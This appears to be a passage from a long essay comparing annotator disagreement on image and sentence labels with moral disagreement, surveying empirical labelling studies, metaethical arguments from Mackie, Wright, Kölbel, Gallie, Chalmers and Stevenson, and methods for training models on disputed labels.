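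Talking seems to work better than exchanging written reasons once. In a later experiment on the same kind of sentence, live argument between workers raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed people general justifications. For perceptual labels, discussion worked by sharing evidence when the five researchers reviewed ImageNet photographs together. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues studied medical experts settling their differences over recordings in which the reading of one part can affect the reading of others.

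None of this involves a moral verdict. The closest comparison comes from an experiment that measured how uncertain raters were about each item and why, then either gave them more context or had them discuss it. One task was to rate how similar two words are, and the other was to rate how toxic a comment is. For the most uncertain tenth of the items:

| Task | Fall in ambiguity | Fall in disagreement between raters |
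|---|---|---|
| Similarity of words | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Toxicity of comments | 25.7% | 11.2% |

The remedies improved clarity at least as much for the toxic comments as for the word pairs, but increased agreement only half as much. We would expect this if people disagreed about toxicity partly because their standards differed. But this is a single experiment, and toxicity is only partly a moral matter.

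People sometimes change a moral view when they meet a good argument against it, so discussion could change some people's views about the daughter and her father's letters. But nobody seems to have run an experiment like Schaekermann and colleagues' with moral cases in one arm and factual cases in the other. It would need to avoid paying people for agreement and ask them again some weeks later, to see whether those who gave way had changed their minds or just wanted to end the conversation.

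### Telling two camps from general uncertainty

Suppose 100 people from each of two countries label a comment "offensive" or "not offensive", and the total comes out at 100 to 100. Any of these three situations would produce that result:

| Country A says "offensive" | Country B says "offensive" | Agreement between two people from one country | Agreement between people from different countries |
|---|---|---|---|
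| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first row, nationality makes no difference, and the group as a whole is divided or unsure. In the last row, there are two camps, each with no internal doubt. Researchers distinguish these cases by dividing chance-corrected agreement within groups by chance-corrected agreement between groups. A ratio of 1 means that two people from the same group agree no more than two people from different groups.

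The ratio can reveal a division only between groups that the researcher chooses to compare. If religious and secular people disagreed, comparing countries instead could give a ratio near 1 and make two groups with firm opposing views look like general uncertainty. The bell-curve test that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski applied to NLI can detect two peaks in the ratings of a sentence pair without predefined groups, but it does not show which raters form each peak.

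### Countries and pictures of birds

Differences between countries appear even in labels for ordinary things. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) analysed a contest in which people searched a large photograph collection for labels that a program might have got wrong. The contest covered 23 labels that the researchers considered uncontroversial, including "bird", "muffin", "coach" and "funeral". Raters in the United States, India and Canada then gave 19 answers per picture on whether the label applied. For the more doubtful pictures, other raters in the United States and India judged whether the program had been right.

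Of 10,668 picture-label pairs, 4,104 (38%) were ambiguous, meaning that the raters did not clearly settle on yes or no. The share was just over half for "bird", 87% for "coach" and 3 out of 55 for "graduation". The contest rewarded people for finding hard cases, which raised these shares.

Parrish and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the way a picture depicts the label, the wording of the task and the raters' backgrounds. When raters only had to say whether a label applied, they agreed more with people from their own country than with people from the others. For one picture, 92% of the American raters said "bird" while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. This may not be a national difference in what counts as a bird. Each picture had only seven Indian answers per task, so the 86% is probably six people out of seven. The first task used only 13 raters in India, who labelled thousands of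 pictures each, so a habit that spread through one office could look like a national difference. Since "unsure" doesn't mean "not a bird", the two groups may also have the same idea of a bird but differ in how certain they want to be before giving a definite answer.

Other photographs show no such pattern. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) used Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labeled by the families who took them, and compared annotators from the region where a photograph was taken with annotators from elsewhere. The two groups disputed labels at similar rates, which suggested that regional differences in what labels mean were not an important source of variation. Groups do name some things differently, as the American and British uses of "weasel" also show, but these differences seem to appear mainly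 at the edges of a category. Apparently no study has tested on a similar scale whether NLI answers vary with annotators' country or outlook.

### Countries, moral values and offensive comments

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this kind on a value-laden label. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each person to rate how offensive 40 English-language comments were on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the full set. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, covering care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers used the answers to sort people into six groups with similar values, which cut across the regions.

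The table shows the regions and value groups with the highest and lowest ratios, and North America for comparison.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| People who put little weight on purity | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |
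| People who endorsed the moral statements least | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Seven of the eight regions had a ratio above 1, so region makes a difference. But two people from the same region agreed only slightly more often than chance, far less than people within the two solid camps in the last row of the earlier example. The researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to divide people, which lowers the agreement scores further.

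Slips can't explain scores this low. The comments came from Jigsaw's datasets, and Gordon and colleagues found that annotators departed from their stable answers about 18% of the time on closely divided toxic comments. If everyone shared the same stable opinions, with half of the comments considered offensive, and departed from them that often, kappa would be (1 − 2 × 0.176)², or 0.42, three times the highest regional score. This estimate is rough because it assumes two answer options instead of five. Still, most of the disagreement must be between neighbours who read the comments differently or apply different standards to them.

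Regional majorities can also differ by chance. Davani and colleagues list comments that most raters in four regions called "offensive" and most raters in the other four called "not offensive". In one, the commenter asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. With as few as three raters per region, general uncertainty could produce the same list. If people in every region were evenly divided about a comment, the eight regional majorities would split four to four 27% of the time.

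Moral outlook seems to explain more than geography does. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion analysis of the same participants, Davani, Díaz and colleagues found that regions differed significantly even after controlling for age, gender and social status, and that people's concern for care and purity accounted for much of this difference. An individual's own values mattered more than the typical values of their country. Half of the participants had received a definition of extremely offensive language, but the regional differences appeared in both groups. An unclear category is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a one-sentence definition may do little to clarify it, since Röttger and colleagues found that only long guidelines increased agreement.

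Results for the value groups were more mixed. People who put little weight on purity agreed with one another more than people in any region did, but those with the lowest endorsement of the moral statements agreed less with one another than with outsiders. People who reject the same moral principles may have nothing else in common.

Raters disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups such as Muslims or transgender people. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments chosen because they were likely to divide people, and 0.31 for comments that a program had picked out for their moral language. Comparing the moral comments with the second set is unfair because the researchers selected that set for disagreement, but they did not select the comments about social groups that way.

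## Arguments that moral disagreement differs in kind

Asking two people the same moral question repeatedly can show that they hold steady, opposite answers, but not whether there is anything for either of them to be wrong about. Philosophers have tried to settle that by argument. Some hold that moral questions lack the kind of answer that questions about photographs have, or that both sides of a moral dispute can be free of fault. Others hold that the two sides are disputing how to use a moral word, or that they want different things. If one of these arguments works, moral disagreement has a source that disagreement about whether a blurred photograph shows a deer lacks, though other disputes about pictures and sentences may share it.

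### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In his 1977 book *Ethics*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective moral facts, meaning moral facts that hold whatever people happen to think. One of his reasons was the variety of moral opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) considers several ways of filling out his brief statement. In one version, which takes its last premise from Gilbert Harman, the argument is:

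1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods and between groups within one society.
2. People's different ways of life explain this variation better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values and most people perceive them badly.
3. If the best explanation of people's moral beliefs does not mention moral facts, we have no good reason to believe in such facts.

Therefore, we have no good reason to believe in objective moral facts.

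The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* recounts Mackie's example of two cultures with different views of monogamy. He thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too, but he thought scientists disagree because they are guessing from inadequate evidence.

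Most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H came from a poor view of the animal, which fits Mackie's account of disagreement in science. But his account of moral disagreement also fits some judgments about language. Different reading habits probably explain the even split over the parachute pair, and this explanation does not assume an objective fact about entailment that half of the annotators misperceived. So the second premise, if true, separates moral labels from most labels on photographs, but not from labels on sentences.

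The encyclopedia entry points out a weakness in the argument: explaining moral beliefs by people's ways of life doesn't settle whether there are moral facts. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and monogamy might still be the better arrangement. Similarly, a child may believe that the earth is round only because a teacher said so. A defender of Mackie would answer that the teacher's belief traces back through other people to someone who had evidence of the earth's shape, whereas moral beliefs never trace back to an observed moral fact. That answer depends on Harman's premise, and disagreement adds little to it.

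A more direct version of the argument adds the premise, for which the entry quotes David Wiggins, that people in favourable circumstances will come to agree on any true moral claim. Lasting disagreement among careful, informed people would then count against moral facts. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that people may never discover them, but Russ Shafer-Landau, who believes in them himself, thinks this position has "about zero appeal".

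### How realists reply

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, mostly answer Mackie by denying his contrast between moral and scientific disagreement. Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, claims that people could in principle resolve genuine moral disputes by coherentist reasoning, adjusting their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. In a later book, Brink stresses how little systematic reflection of this kind people have done.

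Realists also point to simpler causes of moral disagreement. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Smyth (2021) suggests that people who differ only about an act's consequences may not disagree morally, since they may share a principle. Shafer-Landau adds that people may resist a moral view out of self-interest, because it makes something they want to do look immoral. Annotators have no such reason to resist labeling a deer correctly.

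If these replies are right, moral disagreement differs only in degree. Moral disputes would have the same causes as disputes about photographs, but people would be missing more information and be more tempted to ignore what they have.

Whether moral disagreement can survive full information is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich propose one dispute that might survive it. They draw on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white Americans in the South tend to accept violent responses to insults more than those in the North. Cohen and Nisbett trace the difference to settlers from herding economies, where a man with a reputation for retaliating was less likely to have his cattle stolen. Neither group seems to lack any relevant fact, but Doris and colleagues call their conclusion tentative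 because neither group may have reflected on its views in the way Brink recommends.

Brink's reply is hard to test because nobody has said how much reflection is enough. Whenever a dispute persists, a realist can say that the two sides have not thought about it long enough. Philosophers also disagree about what else counts as a shortcoming. Many treat strong emotion as a distortion, for example, while others think emotions help people notice what matters.

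Brink and Shafer-Landau concede that some moral questions may have no right answer, because a word is vague or because two values cannot be weighed on a common scale. Those disputes would resemble the one about when dough becomes a bagel. Don Loeb and others object that the fiercest moral disagreements do not seem to involve vagueness. Competent people would probably notice that a question was vague and lose confidence in their answers, but philosophers who have spent years on abortion or eating meat often remain sure of their opposite views.

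Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realism is only the claim that some objective moral truths exist. A realist could therefore concede that the hardest dilemmas have no objective answers and still hold that claims on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that pain is bad, are objectively true. Shafer-Landau argues that if lasting disagreement were enough to show that a subject has no facts, there would be no philosophical facts either, including any that Mackie's argument relies on.

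### Wright's test for whether a subject has facts

Crispin Wright tried to distinguish subjects that have facts from subjects that don't by examining the disputes within them. *On Being in a Quandary* (Wright 2001) starts from a rough contrast between disputes of inclination and disputes of fact.

| Dispute of inclination | Dispute of fact |
|---|---|
| Snails are delicious | The snails that people eat in France do not live in Scotland |
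| Infidelity is all right if nobody gets hurt | Affairs sometimes support a marriage |
| A Pacific sunset is better than any Impressionist painting | The sun will set at a certain time tonight |

Disputes in either column may go on for ever. But people who disagree about snails as food might reasonably agree to differ, with neither at fault, while it is hard to imagine when that would be reasonable for people who disagree about where snails live. The second row resembles Shafiei and colleagues' dilemmas, in which annotators nearly always agreed about who would benefit but often disagreed about what to do.

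The contrast is intuitive but not precise, and grammar doesn't make it more precise, since every entry in the table is an ordinary statement. Wright's 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity* proposes a test called Cognitive Command. A subject passes if we can know, just from understanding it, that any disagreement about it must involve a cognitive shortcoming, such as missing evidence, faulty senses or bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* explains that the test exempts disagreements that come from vagueness. Wright's book also exempts disagreements between people who differ only in how much evidence they want before they commit themselves.

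| Dispute | Must somebody have a cognitive shortcoming? |
|---|---|
| Whether the blurred animal is a deer | Yes, a poor view of it |
| Whether a toy gun is a gun | No, but "gun" is vague here, so the case is exempt |
| Whether a safe landing follows from gliding under a parachute | Perhaps not, but the case is exempt if people only want different amounts of evidence |
| Whether snails are delicious | No, and neither exemption applies |
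| Whether eating meat is wrong | Philosophers disagree |

Wright's test of cognitive command requires that any disagreement involve a cognitive shortcoming, unless it results from vagueness or from differences in how much evidence people require. Labels on photographs and sentences can pass this test because many of the disputes about them that involve no such shortcoming fall under these exemptions. If morality failed the test as taste does, with neither exemption applying, moral disagreement would differ in kind from disagreement about labels. Wright holds that moral realism is unacceptable unless morality passes.

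The last row shows the main difficulty with applying the test. *Comrades against Quietism* (Wright 1998) quotes Simon Blackburn's doubt that anyone can tell whether a moral disagreement shows a cognitive defect without first deciding whether moral claims describe facts or express attitudes. The test was supposed to settle that question. For example, a realist who thinks that eating meat is wrong will say that anyone who disagrees has failed to appreciate something, while someone who thinks that moral claims express attitudes will say that the person who disagrees has not missed anything.

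Others worry that Wright's cognitive command test is too easy to pass. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, lists this among Timothy Williamson's objections, and Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, sets out the reasoning. Two people who disagree about whether snails are delicious also disagree about whether the available evidence justifies saying so. One of them must have misjudged or ignored some of that evidence, which is a cognitive shortcoming, so even judgments of taste pass. Wright could deny that there is a fact about what the evidence justifies in matters of taste, but he would then need another test to show this.

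Experiments, including surveys of annotators, cannot settle the question either, because they show only what actual disputes are like. The test depends on whether a dispute in which neither side has any shortcoming is possible, so morality could fail the test even if every actual moral dispute came from ignorance.

Moral claims could fail the test and still be true. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares truth with identity. "The same" has one meaning, but what makes something the same depends on what it is. A table is the same one as yesterday if it has followed a continuous path through space and time, and two numbers are the same if the things they count can be paired one to one. Wright suggests that what makes a claim true similarly depends on its subject. A claim about snails in Scotland is true because of the snails, but a moral claim might be true if good reasons support it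 and would still support it however far people extended and improved their information.

Mackie held that people intend their moral claims to be true, but that all such claims are false. Wright objects that people already distinguish better and worse moral opinions by demanding standards, and he asks why opinions that meet those standards should not count as true. If he is right, people can make moral mistakes even if moral disagreement differs in kind from disagreement about photographs.

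### Whether both sides can be free of fault

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. He lists moral value among the possible subjects, though he mostly uses examples of taste. In one, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well, and neither seems to have any reason to change her mind.

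Kölbel then gives a proof that no disagreement is faultless:

1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
2. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If he is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.

Therefore, one of them has made a mistake.

The proof doesn't depend on painting, so it applies equally to taste, morality and photographs. Anyone who thinks some disagreements are faultless has to reject one of its steps or explain what "faultless" means.

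Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, distinguishes two kinds of fault, holding a false belief and forming a belief badly. A man with very poor eyesight who steps into the road may be right that no traffic is coming, but he had no good grounds for being sure. Someone else may take every reasonable care and still end up with a false belief. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realists can accept faultless moral disagreement if "faultless" means only that nobody formed their belief badly. According to Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Wright once held a similar view about people who share all the relevant information and standards. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how someone who has all the evidence and reasons perfectly could still reach a false belief, or why a method that misled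 her should count as perfect.

Another response is that Olivia and Felicity are each describing their own taste. Then neither is wrong, but they do not disagree, just as two people do not disagree when one says "I am tired" and the other says "I am not". Kölbel objects that people distinguish a claim about a painter from a claim about their own preferences. If he prefers Matisse on Monday and changes his mind on Wednesday after looking at more paintings, he will say that his Monday belief about Matisse was false, but that he was right at the time about what he preferred.

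Kölbel changes the fourth step of the proof so that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue from one's own perspective. He holds that people have different perspectives on some subjects, and he calls claims about those subjects discretionary. He thinks that people learn which claims are discretionary when they learn to talk. A teacher will correct a child who says that a room has 24 chairs when it has 25, but will let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if the teacher hates it.

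Wright replies that this does not make the disagreement faultless. From Olivia's perspective, Felicity's belief is false, so Olivia should still think Felicity is wrong, and Felicity should think the same of Olivia. If Olivia instead judges Felicity's belief from Felicity's perspective, she can accept it alongside her own, but then they no longer disagree, just as a person in New York who says that it is hot does not disagree with a person in Scotland who says that it is cool.

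Wright had earlier proposed a weaker logic in which one can conclude that Olivia and Felicity can't both be right, but not that one of them is mistaken. He now rejects that as well, partly because anyone who holds a view seems committed to thinking that people who deny it are mistaken. He thinks his idea that truth takes different forms in different subjects offers a better account.

Kölbel's criterion gives mixed results for morality. Few teachers would accept a child's claim that bullying is fine the way they would accept a remark about ice cream, so by the rules that people teach, many moral claims are not discretionary. Others might be, such as the claim that a family with a modest income should give a tenth of it to charity. If so, the criterion would group some moral disputes with disputes about taste and others with disputes about chairs.

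### People with normal sight disagree about pure green

If faultless disagreement exists, perception may contain some too. A light looks pure green to someone if it looks neither bluish nor yellowish. C. L. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) brought to philosophers' attention experiments in which people look for the light that appears pure green to them. People with normal colour vision choose wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres, but each person's choice varies by only a few nanometres between attempts. A light that looks pure green to one person can therefore look slightly blue to a second and slightly yellow to a third, and their judgments would be much the same a week later.

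People with normal vision can disagree about exact shades even in good light, when they know the colour word and have not made a slip. In *Sexism, Racism, Ageism, and the Nature of Consciousness* (1999), Ned Block argued from this variation that it would be arbitrary to say that one group of normal people sees the shades correctly and the others do not. Michael Tye disagreed in *The Puzzle of True Blue* (2006), holding that if a colour chip looks pure blue to one normal person and slightly green to another, at most one of them sees it as it is. In his view, human eyes evolved to tell broad colours apart reliably, but there was no evolutionary reason for them to be accurate about exact shades.

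Philosophers can explain disagreement about pure green in the same ways as disagreement about Matisse. They can say that one side is wrong although nobody can tell which, that each person is describing how the light looks to them, or that the truth about exact shades depends on the perceiver. Whichever they choose, faultlessness would not set moral disagreement apart from perceptual disagreement, because the best perceptual example is at least as convincing as the moral ones.

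The pure-green dispute concerns only a narrow part of the range of colours. People who disagree about whether a light is slightly blue still agree that grass is green. Wright argues that anyone who would not call certain shades "red" either can't see properly or doesn't understand the word, whereas nobody has to call any particular flavour "delicious". Moral words seem to be more like "red" in this respect, since nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. That suggests moral words differ from colour words in degree, with a larger disputed area around the clear cases.

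The comparison between moral disagreement and disagreement on perceptual and linguistic labels is imperfect. A person who sees no difference in color between ripe tomatoes and grass has a visual defect. But a sadist who is indifferent to torture may see everything other people see and fully understand what they mean by "wrong". Moral realists say the sadist is missing a fact, while their opponents say the sadist lacks a concern that other people have.

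### Concepts whose proper use is in dispute

Some philosophers think that moral disputes are about moral concepts themselves. In 1956, W. B. Gallie described concepts that he called essentially contested, including democracy, art and social justice. His paper, *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives seven conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The concept is a term of praise or criticism for some kind of achievement.
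2. The achievement is complex, so it has several parts.
3. People can rank the parts differently when they explain why the whole is valuable.
4. The achievement can change in ways that nobody could have predicted.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an example that they all accept.
7. Their continuing competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in that example.

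Gallie meant the last two conditions to show that the sides share a concept and are not confused by a word with two meanings. He imagined a sport in which a team becomes "the champions" by playing best, with no points to decide it. One team's supporters value speed and another's value strategy, and each group sincerely claims the title for its team. They all admire the same game, and the teams may play it better because of the argument.

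"Gun" fails the first condition because it is not a term of praise or criticism, and ReImageNet's annotators could settle whether a toy gun counts as a gun with a rule. "Fair" fits the conditions much better. It is a term of praise for a way of sharing things out, and people can give different weights to need, effort and equality. A rule that settled the meaning of "fair" would decide the dispute in one side's favor.

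Gallie's account suits specific moral terms such as "fair" better than the general verdicts, such as "wrong", that many datasets collect. It is hard to name an original example that everyone who uses the word "wrong" is trying to follow, or to say what parts its meaning has. An act can be wrong because it is cruel, dishonest or disloyal, but these look more like reasons for calling it wrong than parts of the meaning.

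If Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept are met, disagreement over a label would differ in kind from ordinary labeling disagreement, because annotators can agree on all the facts of a case and still have reasons to insist on their own use of the word. But this difference would not exactly separate moral from factual labels, since "art" meets the conditions and need not be a moral term, and plain moral verdicts may not meet them.

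### What remains when the word is gone

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and see whether they can still find a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

| Dispute | Banned words | What the two sides may still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
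| Is a toy gun a gun? | "gun" | Nothing about the object |
| Does a safe landing follow from gliding under a parachute? | "follows", "entailment" | How likely a safe landing is |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | "wrong" | How much animals suffer, and what people should eat |

Both sides of the first dispute agree that the object is plastic, shaped like a pistol and unable to fire. They may still disagree about which label would make the dataset more useful, but that is a question about the dataset rather than the object.

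The disagreement over the parachute pair could be about the word "entailment" or about something more. If both annotators think a safe landing is 95% likely, but one reserves "entailment" for certainties, they would have nothing left to dispute if they stopped using the word. If one says 95% and the other says 60%, they disagree about the world or about what the first sentence suggests. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski came close to running this test by having annotators answer on a slider, and about a fifth of their pairs still divided people into two groups.

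The encyclopedia entry on moral disagreement gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. If they stop using "wrong", they may find that they disagree about how much pigs suffer, which evidence could help settle. But suppose they agree about that and every other fact. Jane will still say that people should stop eating meat, and Eric will still say that they need not. If they also stop using "should", Jane can talk about reasons or about what she would blame people for, and Eric will disagree again, and so on until they have no moral vocabulary left.

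Chalmers thinks that some concepts may be so basic that no simpler words can replace them, and that the moral "ought" is a plausible candidate. A dispute over such a concept may be real even when people have no other words for it. His method therefore distinguishes the meat dispute from the toy gun dispute fairly well, since people can drop "gun" without loss. But it does not show whether Jane and Eric disagree about a basic moral fact or just want different things.

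Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, note that philosophers have used both faultless and merely verbal disagreements to argue for a deflationary view of a subject. If a moral dispute disappeared once the parties stopped using the disputed word, they would disagree less than they had seemed to, but they could still be mistaken about something else.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell pointed out that an argument over a word can still matter. They discuss radio callers who argued about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The callers all knew what the horse had done. Those who would not call a horse an "athlete" were arguing about what the word should cover, and so about who deserves a certain kind of admiration. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic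 negotiation. Jane and Eric could be doing the same, since calling something "wrong" puts it among the things people blame each other for.

Negotiating over words is not unique to moral disputes, since ReImageNet's annotators did it too. But the annotators had no stake in the outcome, whereas Jane wants Eric to stop eating meat.

A thought experiment that goes back to R. M. Hare in 1952 gives a better reason to think that moral disagreement differs in kind. Hare imagined two groups who both use "good" to commend things but apply it to different things by different standards. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later supposed that our use of "right" depends on how much happiness an action produces, and imagined another planet where people also use "right" to guide their actions but apply it according to duties. In both cases, the two groups would still seem to disagree when they met.

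If an American calls a mink a "weasel" and a British speaker does not, their dispute ends once they learn that they use the word differently. But two groups who learned that they used "right" for different things would probably go on objecting to each other's actions. Realists have proposed theories of meaning on which both groups are talking about the same property. Others accept that the groups mean different things and say that they disagree about which property the word *should* stand for. According to the encyclopedia entry, the same problem then arises for "should", which the groups may also use differently.

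### Disagreement in attitude

Charles Stevenson argued that moral disputes involve wishes as well as beliefs. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends who plan to have dinner together may know everything about a restaurant and still disagree because one wants to go there and the other does not. Neither has a false belief, but they can't both have what they want.

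Applied to morality, the argument is:

1. A person who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude against it, and wants other people to share the attitude.
2. People who agree about all the facts can still have opposite attitudes.
3. Opposite attitudes conflict, because people cannot act on both.

Therefore, a moral disagreement can remain when no factual disagreement is left.

This explains why the two groups with different uses of "right" keep arguing, while the two speakers who differ over "weasel" do not. It also fits Jane and Eric, at least if they share a kitchen. Stevenson thought facts mattered, since people often change their attitudes when they learn more, but he denied that they always would.

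As the encyclopedia entry says, realists can agree that moral convictions usually come with attitudes, and that conflicts between attitudes explain why people care so much about moral disputes. Stevenson's conclusion is compatible with people also disagreeing about moral facts. To show that moral disagreement is only a conflict of attitudes, he needs a stronger first premise, that a moral claim only expresses an attitude and does not describe anything.

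Wright objects to that stronger premise by looking at how people reason about morality:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, conniving at stealing is wrong.

Therefore, conniving at stealing is wrong.

A person contradicts themselves if they accept that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then conniving at it is wrong, yet deny that conniving at it is wrong. But suppose the first premise only expresses disapproval of stealing, and the second only expresses approval of disapproving of conniving if one disapproves of stealing. Then a person who accepts both premises and does not mind conniving has merely failed to have an attitude they would approve of having. Wright calls this a failure to live up to one's values, which is less serious than a failure of logic. He acknowledges that Blackburn, who made this early proposal, has since offered other accounts.

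Even so, the weaker version of Stevenson's argument is the best reason to think that moral disagreement differs in kind from most disagreement about labels. A person who calls a blurred deer a horse does not want anything done about it. This difference holds whether or not moral facts exist, because attitudes can conflict in either case. A dispute can also involve both kinds of disagreement, when people disagree about the facts and would still want different things if they agreed on them.

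The disagreement in attitude that Stevenson identified is a feature of practical disputes in general. Moral disputes usually have it and disputes about photographs usually lack it, but there are exceptions on both sides. People who judge a stranger's conduct on a website, knowing that nothing will follow, may have only a mild attitude towards it. A factual label can also become tied to what will happen, as in the apartment-dog experiment, where people hesitated to find a breach of the rules, perhaps because somebody might suffer for it. Two friends choosing a restaurant also disagree in attitude, though their dispute is not moral.

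### What ordinary people think moral claims are

Philosophers often appeal to what people ordinarily think about these disputes, and psychologists have studied those views. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, showed people statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes. People said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told them that someone else disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was mistaken. Someone who called a statement true and the other person mistaken was treating the statement as objective.

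People considered the ethical statements nearly as objective as the factual ones and clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers varied widely among the ethical statements. They were much more likely to say that there is a truth about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong than about early abortion, which most called a matter of opinion. The average for ethics therefore depends on which statements are included, as agreement scores do.

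In *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences* (2017), Jordan Theriault and colleagues found that people regarded moral claims as more like preferences than like facts, nearly the opposite of what earlier studies had concluded. They objected that those studies had used only a few statements and had analysed them in a way that did not allow conclusions about moral statements in general, so they used statistical methods designed to generalise beyond the particular statements. In brain scans taken while people read the statements, moral claims and preferences produced similar activity, especially in a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, while moral claims and facts produced no activity in common.

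The scans are weak evidence about what morality is. The researchers explain the results by suggesting that moral claims and preferences both make readers think about other people's thoughts and feelings, and a claim can do that and still be objectively true. The ratings are more relevant, but they conflict with the earlier ratings, and the choice and number of statements may explain some of the conflict.

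Neither result counts against Mackie's view, since he agreed that ordinary moral claims aim at objective truth but thought people were mistaken to make them. The studies matter more for Kölbel, who holds that a claim is discretionary if people learn to use it that way. Wright thinks people commonly believe in faultless disagreement about basic matters of taste, and he cites Goodwin and Darley's work as a sign that many people do not extend this belief to morality.

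In later experiments, published in 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people regarded a moral claim as more objective when they thought more people agreed with it. If ordinary people partly infer objectivity from agreement, their belief that a moral claim is factual is not independent evidence that disputes about it have an answer. The finding also suggests that people do not treat morality as a sharply separate category, since they seem to place a moral claim nearer to facts or nearer to tastes depending partly on how widely they think it is disputed.

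## What a machine can learn from labels that people dispute

A program could learn something from both Jane and Eric even if they never agree about meat. One premise of the comparison argument is that machines learn categories well from annotators who disagree. The evidence for that premise has so far come from photographs and sentences. Researchers have also trained programs on disputed moral labels, and how well the programs did depends partly on what the researchers wanted them to learn.

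### One disputed item and three ways to train on it

Suppose that ten annotators read about the daughter who secretly opens her father's letters, and that six label her conduct "acceptable" and four "wrong".

Training on the majority label pushes a program towards complete certainty that the conduct is "acceptable", and the four dissenters leave no trace.

A program trained on the label distribution has targets of 0.6 and 0.4. Its penalty (cross-entropy, with natural logarithms) is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives "acceptable" a probability of 60%. If it gave 99%, the penalty would be 1.85. The program learns how large the minority is, but not who belongs to it. The targets could be the same if all ten annotators had been unsure and had more or less guessed.

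Predicting each annotator's answer separately keeps that information. Training one program per person takes a lot of computing, but researchers can train a shared program and add a small adjustment for each person. Suppose the shared part gives the story a score of 0.4 in favour of "acceptable", which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of 60%. Ann has called most breaches of privacy wrong in other stories, so training has given her an adjustment of −2.6. Her score is therefore −2.2, which means a 90% chance that she will say "wrong". Ben's adjustment of +1.8 raises his score to 2.2, which means a 90% chance that he will say "acceptable". If the program predicts all ten people this well, its average penalty per answer is 0.11. A program that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot get below 0.67.

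| Trained on | Prediction for this story | Individual answers it matches | Size of the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Almost 100% "acceptable" | 6 of 10 | Lost |
| Label distribution | 60% "acceptable" | 6 of 10 | Kept |
| Each annotator's answers | "Acceptable" for six people, "wrong" for four | Up to 10 of 10 | Kept, by counting |

The last method works only if people's answers to other items help predict their answer to this one. If the four dissenters had made careless mistakes, their other answers would not set them apart, and the program would predict 60% for everybody. When knowing who the annotator is improves the predictions, people probably differ in stable ways, though the difference may be a habit of labelling rather than a moral view.

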